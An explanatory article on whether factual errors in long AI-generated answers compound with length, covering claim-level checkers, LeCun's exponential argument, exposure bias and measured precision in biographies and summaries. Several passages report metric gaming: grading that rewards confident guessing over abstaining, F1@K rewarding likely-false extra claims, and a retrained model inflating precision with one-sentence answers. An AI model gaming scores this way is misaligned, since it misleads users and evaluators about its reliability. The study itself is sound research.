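# Factual errors in long AI-generated text: whether they compound with length, and how consistency checks catch them

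## How long answers are generated and how their errors are counted

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When someone asks a chatbot about the life of a minor politician, it will usually return several fluent paragraphs, and some of the dates and offices in them may be wrong. A statement that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported by any source is usually called a hallucination, or fabrication. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists made-up references, wrong dates and invented events among the common forms.

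A model builds on its own earlier sentences, so a false sentence early in a long answer might lead to more false ones, and the answer might become less reliable as it gets longer. People often describe this by saying that errors "compound". Whether they do depends on how the model writes, what counts as one error, and the programs that count the errors, which are used because checking thousands of claims by hand is slow and expensive.

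### How one sentence shapes the next

Models write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To choose a token, the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far as input and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer input. That is autoregressive generation. In symbols, if x is the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the answer,

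p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Every factor after the first is conditioned on earlier parts of the answer. Suppose the model has written that a composer studied in Vienna, when she actually studied in Graz. That sentence is now part of the input, along with the user's question, and plain generation has no step that deletes it. A following sentence about her teachers will tend to be consistent with her having studied in Vienna. The model may still state a correction later in the answer. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, can also discard a bad draft at that stage, though it generates both the thinking and the answer token by token in the same way.

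The formula shows only that an earlier error can influence the text that follows, not how strongly. A true opening sentence constrains the rest just as a false one does.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A 300-word answer usually mixes true and false claims, and often a single sentence does too. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies from three commercial systems. They counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore used a smaller unit, the "atomic fact", which is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. "Atomic claim" is a safer name, since many of these sentences are not facts.

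Here is an invented biography of an invented person:

> Ingrid Tveitmoen was a Norwegian marine biologist who taught in Bergen for thirty years. In 1974 she won the Halvorsen Medal for her work on cold-water corals.

It splits into eight claims:

1. Tveitmoen was Norwegian.
2. She was a marine biologist.
3. She taught in Bergen.
4. She taught there for thirty years.
5. She worked on cold-water corals.
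6. She won the Halvorsen Medal.
7. She won it in 1974.
8. She won it for her work on corals.

Suppose that, according to a reliable reference work, she spent twelve years in Bergen and the medal dates from 1978. Claims 4 and 7 are then false. The answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 6/8, or 75%. The formula is P = S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Counting by sentences would give 0/2, because each sentence contains a false claim.

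Min and colleagues define precision relative to a particular source of knowledge, such as Wikipedia, and give every claim equal weight, so a wrong year counts as much as a wrong profession. Splitting the text into claims can also turn one mistake into several errors. If Tveitmoen never won a medal, the model has made up one thing, but claims 6, 7 and 8 all fail. In Min and colleagues' own data, annotators marked some claims "irrelevant" because they depended on an earlier claim that had turned out to be unsupported. The published scores add up only if those claims stay in the total, which lowers precision.

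### Three things "errors compound" can mean

Someone who says that errors compound may mean only that a longer answer contains more false claims in total. They may instead mean that a larger share of its claims is false, or that earlier false claims cause later ones, which is called error propagation.

A long answer can contain more errors than a short one even when no error causes another. If a model has a 10% chance of getting each claim wrong, regardless of the claim's position or what came before it, an answer with 20 claims will contain 2 false ones on average, and an answer with 100 claims will contain 10. The chance of at least one false claim rises from 88% to nearly 100%, but precision averages 90% in both cases because the model does not become less reliable as the answer gets longer.

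The share of false claims can also rise without any propagation. Suppose a model starts with the facts it recalls most reliably, and gets one in ten of its first 20 claims wrong and one in five of the next 80. That makes 2 + 16 = 18 false claims in 100, and precision drops to 82%. Correcting the two early errors would not change the other 16. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, call this explanation facts exhaustion, meaning that the model runs out of facts it recalls reliably and fills the remaining space with claims it is more likely to get wrong.

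Errors can propagate even if the share of false claims stays constant as answers get longer. Suppose 5 claims in every 100 go wrong on their own and each causes the next claim to be false too. About 10 in 100 claims are then false at any length, and correcting the 5 original errors would prevent the other 5. A graph of precision against length cannot distinguish this case from one in which all 10 errors are independent. Distinguishing them requires changing an early claim and observing whether later claims change.

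### Automatic checkers: FActScore, SAFE and BAFE

To develop FActScore, Min and colleagues first paid freelancers to check AI-generated biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography because each contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system that wrote it. They then automated the process, and most later tools derive from this automatic version. One language model splits the answer into claims, the program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a second model labels each claim true or false based on those passages.

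Zhao and colleagues point out two weaknesses in FActScore. It checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, so it marks true claims as unsupported if they appear only elsewhere. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it marked the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported, though the film's page confirms it. It also checks each claim in isolation, and a claim like number 7 above ("She won it in 1974") is hard to judge without knowing who won what.

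SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, checks claims using Google searches. It rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches per remaining claim before giving a verdict. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that in the original test, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements.

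Zhao and colleagues built a third checker, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), for an experiment on answer length. BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim, runs one Google search, and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. To compare the three checkers, three university students, who could use the whole internet, labelled 786 claims from 18 biographies, and their majority vote was treated as the correct label.

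| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | Five web searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one web search | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

FActScore's 70% can be reconciled with the error rate of under 2% that Min and colleagues reported for it, because their figure is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole batch of answers. In that comparison, a false claim that the checker accepts cancels a true claim that it rejects. Their annotators also worked from Wikipedia alone. SAFE's extra searches seem to have helped little. When it checked whether the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, it kept retrieving the same snippet about "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards,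 and got the answer wrong. BAFE's single search found the Wikipedia article that gives the four nominations.

The comparison was small, covered only biographies, and was run by the people who made the winning tool. Even at face value, 89.31% accuracy means that about 84 of the 786 claims were misjudged. That error rate is large compared with the differences between short and long answers that BAFE was built to detect, which are a few percentage points. The comparison between short and long answers would still hold if the mistakes fell evenly on both, but they may well not. A checker can easily confirm a famous actor's birthplace, but the extra details in a long answer are more likely to be obscure, and these tools give a true claim they can't confirm the same label as a false one. If a checker mislabels more true claims in long answers for this reason, measured precision will fall with length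 even if the real share of false claims stays the same. BAFE's second search reduces this problem by an unknown amount.

A related checker, VeriScore, provides direct evidence of the habit. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), who introduced the tool in *VERISCORE*, asked annotators to compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 9 claims, and were inconclusive for the other 42% or so. Their tool counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited VeriScore with 300 claims that two of them labelled by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and only 65% of those it rejected. So "unsupported" in these studies is best read as "false, or true but hard to find evidence for".

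### What precision leaves out

A model can raise its precision by saying less. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England whose claims are nearly all correct, but which leaves out how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. Their score also excludes any prompt the model declines to answer, so declining the hard ones raises it too.

Wei and colleagues therefore added a recall term when they introduced SAFE and LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long factual answers. One picks a number K of true claims that a complete answer ought to contain. Recall is then R = min(1, S/K), and the combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

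F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

With K = 20, the Tveitmoen biography has P = 0.75 and R = 6/20 = 0.3, which gives an F1@K of 0.43. A shorter version with only two claims, both true, would have a precision of 1, but its recall would fall to 0.1 and its score to 0.18. A longer version with 40 claims, 24 of them true, would have a precision of only 0.6 but a score of 0.75. Favoring the longer version is reasonable if one wants informative answers. But F1@K alone can't show whether longer answers contain a higher share of false claims, because the score can rise even when that share rises too.

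Amatya and colleagues found that a model can score high on precision by giving very short answers. After they retrained a model with FAITH, a method meant to make models more factual, it began answering requests for biographies in a single sentence with 0.4 supported claims on average. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared but the lowest F1@K.

The choice of K is a weakness of F1@K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the models in the comparison, and Amatya and colleagues found that using a different pool of models changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. K also doesn't specify which claims an answer should contain, so with K at 20, any twenty true statements give full recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of reference facts from retrieved documents.

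### Which checkers are in use in 2026

Researchers now use FActScore and SAFE mainly as procedures, which they run with newer models. *It's All Training* (2026) follows the FActScore procedure with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and 500 Wikipedia subjects. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, all on GPT-5.4.

VeriScore has become a common choice for long answers. It extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, opinion and fiction, and reads each sentence with its neighbours to resolve pronouns. When Song and colleagues showed annotators its claim lists beside SAFE's, the annotators preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. One complaint was that SAFE split text too finely, turning a remark about a museum into four overlapping claims that began with "Longwood House is a place". *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure.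 *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version in which one small trained model extracts and judges all the claims in roughly a single pass. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and reuses evidence, whereas the older pipelines run a new search for each claim.

AI companies tend to build their own graders. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI kept the LongFact and FActScore prompts but replaced the checkers with its model o3, which lists the relevant claims and then looks them up on the web in batches of ten, with access to the whole answer. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a hallucination rate of 1.7% on an internal benchmark with a separate grader.

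Such percentages depend on the checker. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subjects' Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

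## What theory predicts about errors in long text

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun popularised a short argument that language models can't be relied on for long answers. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. If a sequence can't return after leaving, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. On his slide, LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

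### How long an answer stays flawless

The steps in this argument can be tokens, sentences or claims. Claims are the most useful unit here because factuality checkers count them. If each claim is true with probability p, independently of the others, then t claims are all true with probability pᵗ. To find the length at which this chance has dropped to some level s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

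t · ln(p) = ln(s), so t = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula from LeCun's assumptions, but they drew a hopeful conclusion from it. A small gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference to how far a model can get without a mistake:

| Chance that each claim is true | Chance that 50 claims are all true | Length at which a flawless answer becomes less likely than not | Expected share of false claims |
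|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 69 claims | 1% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 139 claims | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 claims | 0.1% |

The last column doesn't depend on length, because independent errors leave average precision unchanged. The formula gives the chance that a text has no errors, so a biography with one wrong date counts as a failure just as an entirely invented one does.

In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun also made the stronger claim that the probability of a "nonsensical" answer rises exponentially with the number of tokens. This requires a further premise, that an answer stays wrong after its first error. If every claim after the first false one is also false, and p = 0.99, an answer of 50 claims would be 22% false on average, and an answer of 100 claims 37% false. So the argument predicts a rising share of false claims only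 if errors persist, and pᵗ does not show whether they do.

### Three assumptions and the replies to them

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the exponential error-compounding formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview. Fridman then asked whether a model's output might be pulled back towards the truth, since the truth is presumably well represented in the training text. LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover. This is a good reason to expect errors on unusual questions, but not to expect them to accumulate within an answer, since a one-line answer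 to an unusual question would be at risk too.

The assumption that accuracy stays constant fails in at least one setting. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own earlier mistakes were in the context.

A different objection is that tokens aren't equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of an answer into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding words largely settle. Their formula has two error rates:

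P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

By one estimate, about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If a 1,000-token answer has a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the rest, it has a 40% chance (0.99⁹⁰) of containing no errors. With a 1% error rate on every token, that chance would be 0.004%.

That is a big improvement, but the curve is still exponential if k stays at 9% of n. Arbuzov and colleagues get their slower curves by assuming that k grows more slowly than the text, for example as its logarithm or square root, or that it stops growing once the main facts are settled. This may be true of a long argument that rests on a few decisions, but it seems unlikely for a biography, where each new date or job title is another fact to get right. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together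 on one benchmark.

Their account also allows for errors to propagate. Most slips, such as an odd synonym, do no harm, but after an error on a key token, the later text tends to stay consistent with that error. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) found something similar in mathematics. It had the model generate many continuations from each token in a wrong solution, and labelled a token critical if no continuation from it reached the right answer and fewer than 5% did so from any later token. In calculation errors on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the critical token differed from the token with the visible mistake 56.7% of the time, so a solution can fail because of a word that looks harmless. The finding may not carry over to factual prose, because each step of a calculation uses the result of the previous one, while someone's birthplace usually has little bearing on which prize they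 won.

Critics have most directly attacked the assumption that models can't recover from errors. One commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* considered the matter settled by "inner monologue", the written thinking that reasoning models now do routinely. A model may write a wrong answer, notice the problem and replace it, so the chance of ending with an error rises and then falls. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show how often a model catches a false date in a biography, where there may be no contradiction to notice and nothing to recalculate.

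Miranda proposes to settle the question by fitting two curves to measured success rates at different lengths, one from LeCun's formula and one from a model in which an answer can go off track and return with some fixed probability per step. Miranda's post gives no results. The proposal is for systems with a hard checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, and ordinary factual prose has no such checker.

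### Exposure bias and the worst case

A model might handle its own errors badly because the main stage of training doesn't expose it to them. In that stage, the model predicts the next token of a text that people wrote. Whatever it predicts, its next input contains the token the human author used. When the model later generates an answer, its input contains its own tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Arbuzov and colleagues credit Bengio and colleagues with formalising it in 2015.

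One participant in the forum discussion illustrated this with chess commentary. A model writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model's training data has few examples of how to continue after one. The model continues as if the capture had happened, and the text it is continuing resembles human commentary less and less.

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, and researchers in that field have a bound on how bad it can get. Suppose an answer has T claims, and the model gets each one wrong with probability at most ε as long as everything before it is correct. In the worst case, all claims after the first error are false. The first error falls on claim i with probability at most ε, and it then spoils T − i + 1 claims, counting itself. Adding this up over all positions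 gives

expected number of false claims ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

The number of errors can therefore grow with the square of the length, and the share of false claims can grow in proportion to the length. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the upper bound is 12.75 false claims, or 25.5% of the total. The exact share for a model that never recovers was 22%.

This quadratic upper bound is so high because it assumes nothing about how the model behaves after a mistake. If each lapse produces at most u false claims before the model recovers, the bound becomes uεT, and the share of false claims is at most uε at any length. The quadratic bound therefore describes what exposure bias could do to a model that has learned nothing about recovering, and whether real models have learned to recover is an empirical question.

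Forum participants disagreed about whether a model can learn to correct its own mistakes. One argued that it would need a collection of its mistakes, with corrections, many times bigger than the internet. The post's author replied that the model only needs to correct small deviations as they appear, and that human writing might already teach this. Another commenter offered a proof that sampled text drifts away from human text. If the model's probabilities differ from those of human writing, a typical output of n tokens becomes less probable as human writing by a factor that grows exponentially with n. The post's author pointed out that a text can be very improbable as human writing and still be coherent and true.

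Chatbots also go through later training in which they write their own answers and receive scores for them, so the assumption that they learn only by imitation no longer holds. This training doesn't guarantee that they learn to correct false facts, because the scoring would have to detect those facts first.

### When one false claim makes the next more likely

A simple model covers the range from full independence to permanent derailment. In it, a claim is false with probability a if the previous claim was true, and b if the previous claim was false. If b = a, the claims are independent. If b = 1, every claim after the first error is false, as in the worst case for imitation learning. Miranda's model with recovery has the same form, with 1 − b as the chance of recovering at each step.

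Let f be the share of false claims once it has settled down. A false claim follows either a true one or a false one, so

f = a(1 − f) + bf, which gives f = a / (1 − b + a).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, an error doubles the risk that the next claim is false, but the long-run share of false claims, f, is only 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.51, f is 0.30/0.79, or 38%. The harm depends on the difference between b and a, because f = a / (1 − (b − a)). The fraction of all errors that the dependence adds is exactly b − a, which is 5% in the first example and 21% in the second. Doubling a small risk leaves it small, and the increase applies only after false claims, which are rare in the first example.

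The share also settles quickly. Each further claim multiplies the remaining distance to the plateau by b − a. Starting with no earlier errors, and with a = 0.30 and b = 0.51, the first claim is false 30% of the time, the second 36.3% and the third 37.6%, which is close to the plateau of 38%. Comparing answers of 20 and 100 claims would not reveal dependence of this strength. The share rises slowly only if errors are very persistent. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.95, for example, the chance of a false claim is about 8% at the eleventh claim and 16% at the fiftieth, approaching a plateau of 16.7%.

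In this model, the chance that t claims are all true is (1 − a)ᵗ, whatever the value of b, so LeCun's formula would fit equally well whether or not errors propagate.

The model assumes that only the immediately preceding claim affects the next one, but a wrong birthplace could cause an error ten sentences later. It also treats a as fixed, whereas under facts exhaustion a would rise through the answer. And a measured gap between a and b doesn't necessarily mean that one error causes another, since two neighbouring claims may both be false because they concern the same obscure episode.

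### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied why a model makes the first error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they derived a lower limit on the model's error rate from how often facts appear in the training text. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

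The proof by Kalai and colleagues starts by using a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. A classifier can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't infer a birthday that is missing from the data because birthdays follow no pattern.

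They estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear exactly once, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species she has seen only that once, then roughly one in five of her future sightings will be of a species new to her. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

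The precise statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With sr at 20% and 100 million examples, the limit is about 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size is larger than 20%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

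The limit depends heavily on δ being small, which roughly means that the model assigns high probability to its own outputs about as often as it does to real training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A system that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated in this sense, as is a question-answering database that declines any question it has no entry for. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. The theorem also assumes error-free training data, and errors in real data would probably make the model hallucinate more.

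LeCun blames token-by-token generation, but Kalai and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the order in which a model produces its words. A system that produced a whole paragraph at once would face the same limit if its developers trained it to match the distribution of human text. The theorem doesn't involve length either. But a longer biography of a minor politician has to draw on rarer facts, so the theory gives a reason for facts exhaustion, in which a model runs out of facts it knows reliably.

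Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how models are graded. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, but o4-mini made far more errors, getting more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

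"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the scoring rule in the question and penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

Scoring long answers by F1@K creates a similar incentive. When an answer has fewer than K true claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K), where S is the number of true claims and T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the Tveitmoen biography, which scored 0.43 with K = 20, that threshold is 21%, so optimising for F1@K alone would reward the model for adding claims that are probably false.

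## Measured error rates in short and long answers

Researchers study how length affects error rates in two ways. They either take answers as the model wrote them and compare early sentences with late ones, or ask the model to write about the same subject at several lengths and compare whole answers. They usually use biographies, because these consist of specific claims that someone can look up.

### Early and late sentences in biographies

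When Min and colleagues had people check biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, precision was clearly lower in the later parts for all three systems. They suggested that this was because biographies usually open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in the training text, and because early errors may lead to later ones. Precision also depended heavily on how often a person appeared in that text, with ChatGPT's falling from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest.

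In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (2024), Tu, Meng and colleagues reanalysed some of these hand-labelled biographies, then used the FActScore tool to measure six newer models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 biographies each. They sorted sentences into fifths by relative position (the third of six sentences is at 50%) and averaged the share of supported claims in each fifth. That share was generally highest at the start. The biographies didn't all cover the same people, though, because Claude 3 Opus gave no usable biography for 42% of the names, compared with only 0.4% for Mixtral 8x7B.

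For Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, precision hardly changed from the beginning of an answer to the end, but the number of unsupported claims rose considerably. This can happen if the later fifths contain more claims. Tu and colleagues treat the rising count as a sign that models struggle with long answers, but only the share of claims that are unsupported indicates whether a model becomes less reliable. Their rule for dividing answers into fifths may also inflate the late counts a little, because it puts one sentence of a six-sentence biography in the first fifth and two in the last.

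Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, found the same order in Wikipedia-style biographies, with correct facts first and incorrect ones later. Cutting answers short raised precision by a large margin, as expected if errors gather at the end, but lost some information. Calling an external tool to get the model to produce correct facts again did not help.

These measurements don't explain why later claims have higher error rates. Suppose a biography describes a Polish chemist, then says she studied in Kraków and won a regional prize in 1961. The claim about the prize is the most likely to be false. The earlier claims might have misled the model, but the prize is also the most obscure of the three facts and the hardest for a checker to confirm. Models order facts much as human biographers do, so position, obscurity and the number of earlier errors tend to increase together.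 Separating their effects requires changing one while holding the others constant.

Tu and colleagues turned each claim in ChatGPT's biographies into a question with a proposed answer, such as "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" and "American", and asked ChatGPT whether the answer was true or false. When they asked again with "None of the above" as a third option, ChatGPT no longer marked many supported claims as true, and this happened more often with claims from late in a biography. They asked about each claim without showing ChatGPT the biography, so its lower confidence in late claims probably comes from the claims themselves rather than from earlier errors in the text. This favours the idea that models state the facts they have learned best first. In the newer models, however, the answers varied little with a claim's position. The test is also imprecise, because even the strongest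 models marked only about half of their own supported claims as true.

In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Wikipedia passages about each person. The models made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end of their answers. This is again a rise in the number of unsupported claims, not necessarily in their proportion. The researchers think error propagation is the likely reason, but they did not test this. The models might also have run out of relevant information in the passages and relied on what they learned in training.

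*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports experiments in which each long prompt asked for several facts, and accuracy fell steadily with the order in which they were requested. Because the prompt set the order, the model couldn't lead with its safest facts, so the decline seems to have another cause, unless the prompts happened to put the easier questions first. The paper's explanation is that handling many requests at once puts a growing load on the model.

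### Long summaries and image captions

Running out of remembered facts should matter less when the model has the source in its input. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries ran to as much as 2,000 words. A separate model scored how strongly the article entailed each claim, meaning how confident it was that the claim must be true if the article is. Averaged over the eight article lengths, the scores for two of the models were:

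| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Llama's score falls steadily, with the largest drop at the end. The scores of GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B also fall towards the end, but Mistral 7B's is lowest at the start. Mistral writes token by token like the others, so generating text that way doesn't inevitably cause a late decline.

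Yang and colleagues considered whether summaries end on less important material that is harder to get right. On a set of news articles, the scores of summaries written by people dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6. They then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. Llama put nearly four times as much weight on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or the middle one, while Mistral spread its attention evenly. They infer that hallucination becomes more likely as a model attends more to its own output and less to the source, but this is a correlation across very few models. Splitting a 7,000-token article into pieces, having Llama summarise each piece, and merging the summaries raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75.

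These scores measure whether a claim agrees with the source, not whether it is true. The method also compares each claim with one part of the source at a time, so an accurate closing sentence that combines several passages might score badly.

Zhao and colleagues cite a study of image captions as counterevidence, saying it found that longer descriptions do not lead to more hallucinations. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) instead found that objects mentioned in a caption but absent from the image cluster towards the end of the caption, whether it is short or long. This finding leaves open whether long captions contain a higher share of such objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier hallucinations may lead the model to produce more, but the position of the errors can't establish this, just as it can't for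 biographies.

### Longer answers contain more errors in total

Comparisons of whole answers often confuse the number of errors with the proportion of statements that are wrong. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, while those without one averaged 402. A randomly chosen hallucinated answer was longer than a randomly chosen clean one about 78% of the time, so length was a useful warning sign. But some difference in length would appear even if every statement were equally likely to be wrong, because longer answers contain more statements.

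Fiction shows a similar pattern. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the number of contradictions in long AI-written stories rises roughly linearly with length, which suggests that each additional thousand words adds about the same number. The correlation between length and contradictions was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One might expect faster growth, because the number of pairs of statements that could conflict grows with the square of the length.

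Zhao and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, found a smaller share of supported claims in longer outputs, but Zhao's group considered this evidence unsystematic. When researchers don't control length, long answers may also cover different subjects from short ones or come from wordier models.

### The same subjects at 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the subjects fixed and varied only the length they asked for. They had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, across 26 topics. They added an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The model always output its most probable next token, which largely removed random variation. They scored the answers with their checker, BAFE.

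Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 for the biographies, and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects. The error rate therefore rose by more than half in both sets, from 5.5% to 9.5% and from 1.9% to 3.1%. The difference between the two sets probably reflects how well known the subjects are. *IUQ* (2026) describes a similar gap between the people in FActScore and the topics in LongFact, and suggests the same reason.

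The averages understate how unreliable the extra text is, because a 500-word answer also includes the safe facts that a 100-word answer would contain. The precision of the added 400 words, q, follows from three assumptions: the answers have exactly the requested length, claims are equally dense throughout, and the first 100 words of a long answer are as accurate as a 100-word answer. Then

100 · 94.5 + 400 · q = 500 · 90.5, so q = (45,250 − 9,450) / 400 = 89.5%.

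About 10.5% of the added claims are unsupported, nearly twice the rate in the short answer. By the same calculation, 3.4% of the added claims about the other subjects are unsupported, compared with 1.9% in the short answer.

Precision at 200 words was 92.2%, which allows a finer split of the biographies:

| Part of a 500-word biography | Implied precision |
|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | 94.5% |
| Words 101–200 | 89.9% |
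| Words 201–500 | 89.4% |

Nearly all of the drop comes right after the first hundred words, and the rest of the text is about equally reliable. The exact shape is uncertain, because a change of half a point in the 200-word figure would move the middle row by a full point. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern that doesn't depend on such arithmetic. The share of claims that were supported was 97.1% in first sentences, 92.0% in second sentences, and 90.8% in all sentences after the first.

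If errors accumulated steadily, or if the model gradually ran out of knowledge, precision would keep falling. An early plateau fits better with a model that first uses a few very safe facts about each person, such as nationality and profession, and then draws on many moderately reliable ones.

The third assumption is the weakest, because a 100-word biography summarizes a whole life, whereas the first 100 words of a longer one may describe the person's childhood in detail. If those opening words are less accurate than a complete short answer, the remaining 400 words must be more than 89.5% accurate, and the plateau would begin even earlier.

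### Correlation between neighbouring errors

To look for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues coded each biography as a series of zeros for supported claims and ones for unsupported claims. They then calculated how strongly each label correlates with the label k places later:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)².

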